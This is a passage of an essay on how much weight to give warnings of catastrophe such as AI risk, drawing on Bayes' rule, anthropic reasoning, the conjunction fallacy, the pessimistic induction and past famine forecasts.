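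A sceptic may doubt that the averted disasters were ever close. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* supports this doubt with a calculation. If each of 20 dangerous years had a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all would be about one in a million. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it would be 36 per cent. A long run of apparent narrow escapes is therefore evidence that the risk each time was lower than it seemed. This argument applies to escapes that depended on luck, such as nuclear crises. It is weaker for the ozone hole, if Will Petillo is right that people dealt with the cause.

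A comment on *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, another LessWrong post, compares AI to vehicle engines, which often caught fire until engineers learned from the failures and added firewalls and fire suppression. The commenter thinks people could make AI safe in the same way if they can keep trying designs and cleaning up after the bad ones. People who fear AI doubt that we will get to keep trying, because they expect that a sufficiently capable system could disempower humanity before anyone corrected the mistake. A record of averted disasters is therefore weak evidence about hazards that allow no second attempt.

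The post criticises sceptics such as Bailey for listing only needless fears and leaving out cases such as airships, which people rightly called too dangerous for mass transport. It argues that a list of cases like airships would support the opposite conclusion about AI equally well. As the last row of the table shows, if the compiler of the list missed just five warnings that came true, the correct prior is more than five times the original one.

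### A record kept by survivors

Since nobody would be left to record a fulfilled warning of extinction, it is tempting to raise the prior for this reason too. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that survivors tend to underestimate such risks. In his model, a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption had a probability P of occurring in some past period, and humanity had a probability Q of surviving it. Given that humans exist today, the probability that the eruption occurred is

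PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the survivors' past suggests a risk of 1/11, and the true risk is 5.5 times that. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković concludes that if nobody could survive an event, its absence from the past gives no grounds for confidence about the future.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no such correction is needed. Survivors know their past record, but they also know that they survived, and long survival is evidence that fatal events are rare. Ćirković's 1/11 is the frequency of eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 0.5. When they instead estimate P from the record, the evidence from their survival cancels the bias in the record. With a long enough record, the frequency they observe is a good estimate of the true one.

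Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who has followed events on Earth and would have seen it destroyed. Jill and Jack, her contemporary on Earth, know the same history, so they should give the same estimate, even though only Jill could have seen a fatal eruption. Thomas compares the case in which every eruption is fatal to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. The true chance of heads is probably a little above the observed zero, but for reasons unrelated to anyone's survival.

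After 50 failed warnings of human extinction, Laplace's rule gives a 1/52 chance that the next one will come true. We should use this estimate, as a Martian who had watched the warnings fail would. It already allows for the true rate being above zero. People can check the record only if every such warning has failed, but if the danger had been great, there would probably be nobody left to check it.

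Commenters tested the argument under Rose's (2024) *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that recommends Thomas's paper. Trammell supposed that the annual risk of extinction was equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher figure falls to 5/14, or about 36 per cent, just as it would for the risk of rain after a dry year. The two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence agree on this. Lukas Finnveden found that with two inhabited planets one of the theories gives 38.5 per cent, but he doubts that any large effect is real. Scott Alexander still thought the correction might hold under odd assumptions about which observers to count. Even if he is right, the correction is a much weaker reason to raise the prior than the way people compile their lists.

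### The most that a good argument can show

However one sets the prior, there is a limit to how far a good argument can raise it. Let H be the claim that a warning is true, and let E be the fact that it comes with an argument at least as good as some standard, which a reader can apply without knowing how things turned out. In the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), the top is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom is the fraction of false warnings that have arguments this good. If we call that fraction f, then

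likelihood ratio ≤ 1/f

Starting from odds of 1 to 51, the probability of the warning can't exceed 1/(1 + 51f).

| Fraction f of false warnings with arguments this good | Greatest likelihood ratio | Greatest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 2% |
| 1/5 | 5 | about 9% |
| 1/20 | 20 | about 28% |

For the probability to reach 50 per cent, f has to be 1/51 or less. These figures are maximums because they assume that every true warning has an argument this good. If only half of them do, the figure in the last row drops to 16 per cent. The length of the argument and the brilliance of its author matter only if false warnings usually lack them.

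Suppose historians reviewed the 50 failed warnings and found that none had an argument as good as the one about AI. Laplace's rule, applied to the arguments, would still put f at 1/52, not zero. That would limit the probability that the AI warning is right to just over 50 per cent, however good its argument was. To justify a higher probability, one needs to understand why such evidence would be very unlikely if the warning were false, as astronomers do with orbits.

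A critic of the argument from failed warnings can also try to make f smaller by describing the evidence more exactly. Perhaps a fifth of false warnings had detailed arguments, but far fewer had arguments that also correctly predicted the results of experiments. This is legitimate if the critic chooses the feature before checking which false warnings had it. Any argument is unique if described in enough detail, but most true warnings wouldn't match such a description either, so the top of the fraction would shrink along with the bottom.

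### When the argument may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, came to a similar problem from the opposite direction. They were worried about reassuring reports, in which experts calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Such a report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

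P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

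A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay was heating it.
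- The model, which applies a theory to a particular case, may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

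The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculation is correct. Small risks of error add up in a long argument. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3 per cent.

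Ord and colleagues say that this analysis had a flaw that went unnoticed until the collider had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without correcting for the fact that only survivors can make that observation. But Thomas argues that such corrections are a mistake. Even specialists can disagree for years about whether an argument is sound.

The same formula pulls very high estimates down, as Ord and colleagues note. Take an argument that makes catastrophe 95 per cent likely if it is sound. A reader gives it a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and otherwise falls back on the track-record prior of about 2 per cent:

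0.95 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.285 + 0.014 ≈ 0.30

The result depends almost entirely on P(A), the chance that the argument is sound. Doubling P(A) would nearly double the result, while raising the probability in the argument's conclusion from 95 to 99 per cent would add about one percentage point.

It doesn't take much doubt to put the argument's chance of being sound as low as 30 per cent. A reader who gives the theory 60 per cent, the model 60 per cent and the calculation 85 per cent is already at about 31 per cent. Yet 30 per cent is high given the record. Moving from odds of 1 to 51 to a probability of 30 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 22, which is possible only if fewer than 1 in 20 false warnings have arguments this good. Someone who thinks a fifth of them do can't consistently give this argument a 30 per cent chance unless she has grounds for a higher prior.

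### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader can easily count the record of failures twice without noticing. Suppose she starts from a prior of 1/52, decides that f is 1/20 and arrives at 28 per cent. She then reflects that arguments for catastrophe have usually turned out to be unsound, gives this one a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and puts her 28 per cent into Ord and colleagues' formula in place of the argument's own figure, which gives about 10 per cent. But the failed warnings had already lowered her prior, and f already allowed for false warnings with good arguments, so this last step discounts the new warning again for the same failures.

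She can avoid this by using the two methods separately to estimate the same number. With Bayes' rule, the record goes into the prior and the chance of a persuasive but unsound argument goes into f. With Ord and colleagues' formula, the record supplies the fallback of 2 per cent, and P(A) should come from examining the theory, the model and the calculation. Evidence about how often careful readers overlook flaws in such arguments can also inform P(A), because a list of failed predictions doesn't contain that evidence. She shouldn't use one method's answer as an input to the other, but she can compare the two answers, and a large gap means that she has made a mistake.

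People who believe a warning tend to make a different mistake, which is to multiply likelihood ratios for pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Three reports with a ratio of 5 each would have a combined ratio of 125 if they were independent, enough to raise 1/52 to 71 per cent. If all three rely on the same forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and would all be wrong if that forecast were wrong, the second and third add nothing and the probability is 9 per cent. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is

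combined ratio = ratio for E₁ × P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not H and E₁)

Suppose the second report was certain to appear if the warning is true, and had an 80 per cent chance of repeating the first report's mistake if the warning is false. The second report's ratio is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the two reports together bring the probability that the warning is true to only 11 per cent.

Ord and colleagues make the same point about soundness. A second argument reduces the chance of error only to the extent that it could still hold if the first failed. They praise a later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN for combining arguments in this way. The study argued that any black holes the collider made would decay rapidly. In case that was wrong, it also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A second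 argument can strengthen a warning in the same way. Suppose two independent arguments each have a 30 per cent chance of being sound, and either, if sound, would make catastrophe 95 per cent likely. The chance that at least one is sound is then 51 per cent, and adding the second argument raises the probability of catastrophe from 30 to about 49 per cent.

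## What does it prove that an argument is convincing?

An argument is *convincing* if it persuades a careful reader, and *sound* if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Nobody can observe soundness directly, so at first a reader knows only that an argument has convinced her. How much this should raise her probability that the warning is true depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the fraction of true warnings with arguments that would convince her divided by f, the fraction of false warnings with arguments that would. Suppose arguments for true warnings convince her nine times in ten and arguments for false ones three times in ten. The ratio is 3, so being convinced should raise her probability from a prior of 1/52 (about 1.9 per cent) to about 5.6 per cent. If arguments for false warnings also convince her nine times in ten, the ratio is 1 and her probability should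 stay at 1/52.

### Learned helplessness

Scott Alexander says he is a reader of the second kind on one subject. In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it so obviously right that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read the rebuttals, they seemed just as obviously right. So did the replies to them, and this continued for several more rounds.

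Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Some of them wrote almost as well and seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike all at once. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors of archaeology. He now ignores new arguments on the subject, however good they sound, and calls this "epistemic learned helplessness". He argues from Bayes' rule that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, so he should stick with his prior.

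Anyone can repeat his test without waiting to see how a prediction turns out. At most one of four incompatible theories can be true, so a reader who finds all four convincing has been wrong at least three times. Warnings of catastrophe are rarely incompatible, since a famine and a nuclear war could both happen, but she can read the best case that a hazard will ruin civilisation and then the best case that it won't. If she always agrees with whichever she read last, she is about as likely to be convinced by a false case as by a true one, so her likelihood ratio is close to 1.

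Alexander says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right, which goes a little further than Bayes' rule allows. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged, and a prior of 1/52 for the end of civilisation is still alarming. How well the policy works also depends on how accurate the prior is. He notes that people who resist clever arguments do so by rejecting whatever sounds weird, and that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

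He trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about", and he is glad that some people never learn to distrust convincing arguments, because only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. His policy therefore applies to AI only if arguments for catastrophe are as deceptive as arguments about Atlantis. A list of failed predictions doesn't settle that, because it doesn't show how convincing the arguments seemed.

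### How the argument reached the reader

Even a reader who judges arguments fairly well can learn little from a convincing one if it reached her because it was the best of many. Suppose a single attempt to argue for a false warning has a 5 per cent chance of convincing her, and a single attempt to argue for a true one has a 50 per cent chance. If she hears one attempt, chosen at random, she is 10 times as likely to be convinced if the warning is true. Now suppose fifty people make independent attempts and only the best one spreads. The chance that at least one of them would convince her is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent, for a false warning and almost 100 per cent for a true one, so the ratio drops to about 1.08. It drops because she never sees the attempts that failed, even though she judges each argument as well as before.

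*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a LessWrong post, describes a related effect in defence of people who dismiss the danger as science fiction. False ideas that are dull seldom spread. Suppose there are 100 true ideas and 100 false ones, half of each are exciting, and an idea spreads if it is true or exciting. People will hear all 100 true ideas and the 50 false ones that are exciting. Every dull idea they hear will be true, but only half the exciting ones will be. Being exciting is therefore evidence against an idea, but only among ideas that people have heard, and only if true ideas really do spread without being exciting.

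The post also points out that someone who argues that AI is dangerous has something to gain. She may win status or donations even if the danger is small, and persuading people may save her life if it is real. Her listener should therefore expect her to present the strongest case she can, whether or not it is true. This is a reason to discount any advocate, including an executive whose company sells AI. It may also be unclear who benefits from which belief. The post mentions AI researcher Timnit Gebru's theory that fear of extinction benefits AI companies by encouraging investment.

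Selection does less damage when the reader would have heard the result either way. If researchers announce an experiment in advance and promise to publish whatever they find, nobody can suppress a result that weakens the warning. The reader should also ask how many people have looked for counterarguments. A lack of good arguments for safety is strong evidence of danger if a thousand capable people have looked for them, but weak evidence if nobody has.

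### Does detail make people believe?

Warnings of catastrophe often come with detailed scenarios. A scenario can't be more probable than the outcome it leads to, because it requires both that outcome and other things. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow it.

In April 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students in Vancouver to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2 per cent. The other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. Their average was 3.1 per cent, even though every such disaster would also be a flood in North America.

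That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14 per cent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate when it should have lowered it. The effect was smaller for a question about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, where the average estimate rose from 0.22 to 0.36 per cent when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices.

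The causal link seems to matter more than the number of words. Experimenters asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the experimenters instead combined one man's heart attack with another man's age, which removed the link, the error rate fell to 29 per cent.

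Their best-known experiment also tested arguments directly. In it, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and 85 per cent thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The experimenters then gave another 58 students an argument for each answer. The valid argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The invalid one was that Linda resembled a feminist more than she resembled a bank teller, and 65 per cent found it more convincing. But when 88 students judged a similar pair of arguments about bets on rolls of a die, 76 per cent chose the valid one. People can tell a valid argument from an invalid one more easily when it is obvious how each bet would pay off, but arguments about the end of civilisation are more like the Linda problem than the bets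 on a die.

Psychologists have since disputed what the Linda problem shows, partly because people may not read "probable" in the mathematical sense. Asking about numbers of people instead of probabilities removes much of the error. The forecasting questions are less open to this kind of objection because each participant saw only one version, so nobody could have read one as excluding the other.

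These results only partly support the sceptic. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. The students who considered only a flood may have forgotten about earthquakes, and 3.1 per cent may have been the better estimate of the chance of a flood. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible, but they call scenarios highly misleading as the main way of assessing probability. Their experiment also didn't test the effect of evidence. An extra detail in a scenario is one more thing that has to happen, whereas a measurement that supports a premise can properly raise the probability of the conclusion. A reader should therefore separate a warning's description of what will happen from its grounds for expecting it, and only the grounds should increase her confidence.

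People also become more confident that a possibility is true after they are asked to explain or imagine it, according to experiments reviewed in Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). Koehler argues that to do the task, they temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and consider how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they interpret the evidence and what information they look for, and they give less consideration to other possibilities. He argues that any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis as true is enough to produce the effect. In a later paper on explanation and reliability, Tešić and Hahn report that research has consistently found that confidence also rises when somebody else provides the explanation.

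Anyone who reads or writes a long argument for catastrophe has to assume the catastrophe for a while. If Koehler is right, some of their confidence in it comes from having assumed it. His account applies equally to optimistic arguments, so someone who spends a month explaining how AI will turn out well should also become too confident of that. The effect would favour doom only if people spend more time explaining doom, which is roughly what Tyler Cowen says they do. The obvious remedy is to explain the opposite outcome with equal care before settling on a probability.

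### False theories with good evidence

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about scientific theories. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that were successful in their day but turned out to be false, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humoral theory of medicine and the phlogiston theory of chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* summarises the challenge as the claim that this history leaves no good reason to believe today's successful theories are even approximately true. Philosophers call this argument the *pessimistic induction*. It resembles the rebuttal in the dispute over warnings, because the old theories, like the failed warnings, had evidence that seemed good at the time.

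The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush (2010), in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, replies that past failures count against us only if our case is relevantly similar. The experiments that refuted phlogiston are not evidence against quantum theory, because the two theories are about different things. The pessimist therefore has to argue from facts about people's beliefs, namely that earlier scientists reached false theories from evidence that seemed good, and that our evidence also seems good.

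According to Roush, an argument from the unreliability of earlier scientists has to show first that it is a reason to think we are unreliable, and then that people who think themselves unreliable should lower their confidence in particular theories. She accepts the second step because confidence ought to match reliability. An eyewitness who has been right only half the time when he felt certain should not be certain now. The same rule can raise confidence. If it has rained on 60 per cent of the days when someone thought the chance was 30 per cent, he should say 60 per cent the next time he thinks it is 30. Similarly, a record of warnings could in principle show that people had dismissed them too readily.

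She rejects the first step. Scientists now use methods their predecessors lacked, such as control groups, randomised trials and computers that can search thousands of possibilities. We can also judge reliability without a track record, as an engineer judges a machine by looking at how it works. She shows how other knowledge can override a run of past cases with Bertrand Russell's example of a man who has jumped from a 60-storey building and remarks "So far, so good" as he passes the 40th floor. He is unhurt so far, but anyone who knows about falling bodies knows that he will soon hit the ground. The public Kevin Roose describes, which relaxes as each new AI system arrives without a catastrophe, would be making the same mistake if we knew as much about where AI is heading as we do about falling bodies.

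A pessimist can point out that earlier scientists also had better methods than their predecessors and were still wrong. Roush answers that because their methods had changed too, nobody was entitled to predict their failure from earlier failures. This is the weakest part of her case, because if new methods have repeatedly led to new mistakes, novelty alone is no reason for confidence. A change of method helps only if it deals with whatever went wrong before, and Roush says nearly the same elsewhere in the paper. She thinks the Michelson–Morley experiment, which supported special relativity, used better methods than earlier work on the speed of light. Most earlier physicists had assumed that the speed varied with the observer's motion, whereas Michelson and Morley tested it.

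She also puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, which seems fair for quantum theory, which physicists have tested extensively. A prediction that a new technology will end civilisation has had no comparable test, so the fact that no one has found a specific fault in it is a much weaker reason to believe it.

### What makes an old warning relevant

For warnings, this approach suggests asking whether the checks a new argument has passed would have exposed the mistake in the old one. If so, the old failure is only weak evidence against the new argument. Otherwise, the new argument could contain the same mistake without anyone having noticed.

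If a famine forecast failed because of an untested premise about crop yields, its failure is little evidence against a new warning whose author has measured the equivalent quantity for years and correctly predicted how it would change. But if the forecast failed because farmers changed their methods when food prices rose, and the new warning also leaves out how people will respond, the two are similar in the way that matters, even if one is about wheat and the other about computers. It isn't enough for a critic to say that AI is unlike anything before it, or for a sceptic to say that this is just another prophecy of doom.

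If historians found out why each of 50 warnings failed, they could estimate f, the share of those warnings whose arguments would have passed the checks applied to a new one. Suppose the checks would have exposed the faults in 45 of them. Then at most five would have passed, f is at most about 1/10, and the probability that the new warning is correct could rise from 1/52 to about 16 per cent. Without that work, the critic has to guess how many of the old arguments would have passed.

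The philosopher Kyle Stanford bases his version of the pessimistic induction on *unconceived alternatives*, true explanations that nobody had thought of when scientists settled on a false one. The equivalent for warnings would be a way of avoiding the catastrophe that nobody foresaw. Roush replies that statistical methods developed since the early twentieth century can rule out whole classes of alternatives without anyone having to think of each one. In a randomised trial, for example, unknown causes should affect both groups about equally. This reply is good for claims about how an AI system behaves in a test, because researchers can run the test many times and vary the conditions, but poor for claims about how the world would respond, because nobody can run a randomised trial on civilisations.

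Her reply also helps researchers more than their readers. Researchers who run controlled experiments on AI systems use methods that the famine forecasters of the 1970s did not have. But a reader who trusts an essay about those experiments because it convinces her is doing what the forecasters' readers did. If that method failed them, hers is no better unless she does something they didn't, such as checking the data or looking up how the author's earlier predictions turned out.

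### Checking one premise at a time

She could also judge the argument's premises one by one. A reader who can't judge whether AI will disempower humanity may still be able to check whether a particular system passed a particular test. Reports of test results have their own record, which is probably better than that of prophecies, so the failures of past warnings are weak evidence against a premise about a test result.

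This reply works for premises that the reader can check, but small risks of error add up here too. If she is 95 per cent confident of each of ten independent premises, she should be only 60 per cent confident that they are all true. After confirming them one by one, she is unlikely to feel that there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman note that thinking in scenarios tends to make an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways.

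Checking an argument's premises also can't reveal one that is missing. Everything the falling man says is true at every floor he passes, but he leaves out the ground. The premises that are easiest to check, such as a test score or the amount of computing power a company uses, tend not to be the ones that decide whether a catastrophe follows. A reader may confirm nine premises and then, because those were right, believe the tenth, which says that nobody will be able to stop the system in time.

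People who fear AI often answer that catastrophe could happen in many ways, not just through a single chain of steps. In the comments on *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, its author puts the risk at about 60 per cent, made up of a 20 per cent chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky's model of AI is right and a 40 per cent chance that the model is wrong but catastrophe happens for another reason. Two-thirds of the estimate therefore doesn't come from Yudkowsky's argument. It implies that if the model is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is still 0.40/0.80, or 50 per cent. Someone who used a track-record prior of 2 per cent for that case instead would arrive at about 22 per cent overall. Both estimates give Yudkowsky's model the same chance of being right, so the difference between them doesn't depend on how convincing his argument is.

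### Do specialists do better?

Perhaps specialists can tell good arguments from bad ones even if lay readers can't. Suppose arguments for true warnings convince each group 90 per cent of the time, while arguments for false ones convince lay readers 80 per cent of the time and specialists 10 per cent. An argument for a true warning is then 1.1 times as likely as one for a false warning to convince a lay reader, and 9 times as likely to convince a specialist. So a lay reader should give little weight to her own reaction and a lot to the specialist's. Learning that one specialist, chosen at random, finds the argument convincing would raise a prior of 1/52 to 15 per cent.

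Alexander relies on this difference when he defers to archaeologists. He says he can also fall for medical theories that link every illness to some obscure chemical, unless he is an expert in the relevant subfield. He thinks doctors do well to ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have sifted them, because by some estimates 50 to 90 per cent of medical studies are wrong.

People who know a subject well can still make bad inferences about it. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. In one problem, a woman had a blood clot in the lung. Most of the doctors ranked partial paralysis together with shortness of breath above partial paralysis alone, because shortness of breath is typical of such clots. Two symptoms together can't be more probable than one of them, but across five problems the doctors made this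 kind of error 91 per cent of the time on average. When the experimenters pointed out the error to another group of doctors, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

Training in statistics helped more, but only when the question made the relevant comparison obvious. When students rated only the two key statements in the Linda problem, 82 per cent of those without training made the error, compared with 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. When students had to rank the two statements among eight, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science made it. People needed to recognise that a rule of probability applied, and neither medical knowledge nor advanced courses guaranteed that they would.

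Specialists can also agree on a bad argument. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay had researched the history of eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a justice the student thinks was wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether he saw a flaw in the argument or was just lucky.

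Specialists become reliable mainly by finding out when they are wrong. A doctor, for example, learns whether her patient recovered. Researchers who build AI systems get this kind of feedback on claims about what the systems can do, so a lay reader has good reason to defer to them there. They get no such feedback on whether civilisation will survive those systems, and they may predict that no better than anyone else. Someone could test this by giving specialists disguised versions of old warnings and seeing whether the true ones convinced them more often than the false ones. Until then, a lay reader can't assume that a specialist whose ratio is 9 for the premises also has a ratio of 9 for the conclusion.

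### Arguments that survive criticism

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests that non-specialists can also judge an argument by whether knowledgeable critics have tried and failed to refute it. In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, he says that a reader who can't find a flaw has learned only that she can't find one, but she learns much more if many such critics have also failed. If they had found a flaw, her confidence would have fallen, so their failure has to raise it. Armstrong attributes 30 per cent of the strength of the case for AI risk to the argument itself and 70 per cent to the failure of its critics. He gives these figures without calculating them, and he adds that the most prominent people in AI had not yet made a serious attempt to refute the argument.

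The principle is right, but its value depends on how good the critics are. Suppose a competent critic has a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw in a flawed argument, and never mistakes a sound argument for a flawed one. If five critics work independently and all fail to find a flaw, that result is about 6 times (1/0.7⁵) as likely if the argument is sound as if it is flawed. It would raise the chance that the argument is sound from 30 to 72 per cent. If all five repeat the same objection, their failures count as only one, and the chance rises to 38 per cent.

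Somebody also has to decide whether each criticism failed. Several commenters pointed out that creationists think every criticism of creationism fails. If a believer would dismiss four out of five good criticisms, each critic's chance of finding a flaw that she will accept falls from 30 to 6 per cent, and the failure of all five raises the chance of soundness to only 37 per cent. Alexander had the same trouble with Velikovsky, because he found each rebuttal of the book convincing until he read the reply to it. Armstrong's method therefore works for a reader who can follow an exchange of arguments and tell which side was right, even if she could not have found the flaw herself. That takes less skill than refereeing the original argument, but not everyone can do it.

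Other comments raise doubts that apply even to a good judge. One is that if the experts' failure to refute an argument counts in its favour, its failure to convince them must count against it. Someone replying accepts this but names only Robin Hanson as an expert who had engaged seriously with the argument for AI risk and still rejected it. Another doubt is that good criticisms may never appear if someone controls the discussion, or if the argument is so scattered that few outsiders will read it all. One commenter complained that Armstrong never stated the argument he was defending and only linked to a long document with no clear thesis.

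That complaint is more serious than it looks. Armstrong writes that answering critics became almost routine, because he could usually restate the same case with a different emphasis. We would expect this if the argument were sound and the critics kept missing the point, but also if the argument were vague enough to fit any reply. He treats constant patching as evidence that an argument is flawed, but no one can tell a patch from a change of emphasis until the argument's premises are fixed. The failure of critics should count for much more once the author has written the premises down and said what would refute them.

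### The sceptic's own argument

The argument from failed warnings is also convincing, so a critic can ask how often it has been right. People could have used it to dismiss true warnings as well as false ones. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* proposes collecting historical cases to see how often such dismissals were right. Its author expects that most were, but that the exceptions would persuade many people to look more closely at AI.

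If one warning in 52 is true, someone who dismisses them all will be right 98 per cent of the time and wrong about every real catastrophe. Her argument can't identify the true warnings, because she would make it whether a warning was true or false. It only restates the prior probability that a warning is true. A sceptic can still claim that a new warning starts with a low probability. But her record of correct dismissals is not a reason to leave the evidence unexamined, because she could have achieved it without being able to recognise a true warning.

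The same challenge is a little weaker against learned helplessness, though Alexander's essay is itself persuasive. A reader can test its claim without trusting it by reading both sides of a dispute and seeing whether each convinces her in turn. If they do, she should keep her prior, listen to specialists about the parts they can test, and distrust her own sense that the case is overwhelming. If she can say which side made the mistake, and people who know the subject agree with her, her likelihood ratio is above 1 and she should change her estimate in response to the argument.

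How far it should move her depends on how convincing the failed arguments would have seemed to her at the time, which is hard to tell by introspection. One commenter on the same post suggested that Marxist arguments for the collapse of capitalism had probably been very strong and intuitive. Another replied that they had always sounded "handwavey" and asked for one that would have been persuasive in the past. Both already knew that capitalism had survived, which may have affected how convincing they found the arguments.

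## How convincing were past warnings at the time, the false ones and the true ones?

People who know how an episode ended are poor judges of how it looked beforehand. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more predictable than the others did, and most of them didn't notice that knowing it had influenced them. To judge an old warning fairly, we have to read what people wrote before the outcome. We need to know what mechanism the warning relied on, what measurements supported it, what informed critics said, and which step later failed or held.

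### The famines of the 1970s

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death whatever anyone did. In the first edition he dated the famines to the 1970s, in a passage quoted by a sympathetic review, Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* (1969). In the revised edition of 1971 he changed the date to "the 1970s and 1980s". He also expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve in each year of the 1970s.

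Ehrlich argued that modern medicine had cut death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high. Ceylon began using DDT against malarial mosquitoes in 1946, and its death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954. Populations in poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years, and more than 40 per cent of their people were under 15, so most of the next generation's parents had already been born. Food production had kept up with population growth until about 1958. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 wiped out a decade of advances in developing countries. In 1966 the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India.

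Ehrlich's evidence about population was good, but his evidence about food was much weaker. Two bad harvests were too few to establish a trend, and Ehrlich himself noted that world food output stalled in 1969 largely because rich countries had deliberately cut production after failing to sell earlier surpluses. Some of his most striking figures showed that population growth has to stop eventually, but not that anyone would starve in the 1970s. For example, he calculated that if the population kept doubling every 35 years, there would be about 100 people on every square yard of the Earth in 900 years.

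A reader looking for informed opposition would have found mostly agreement about the danger. McPherson's early 1969 article, *Action to Avert the Population-Food Crisis*, compared three recent books by well-qualified authors. William and Paul Paddock thought the famines were inevitable and wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries it could not save. Max Millikan and David Hapgood, who drew on a conference of 44 experts, said they had no programme likely to secure the world's food "in ten years or a century". Orville Freeman, the US Secretary of Agriculture, was the most optimistic, but even he thought the world had no more than fifteen to twenty years to bring population and food into balance.

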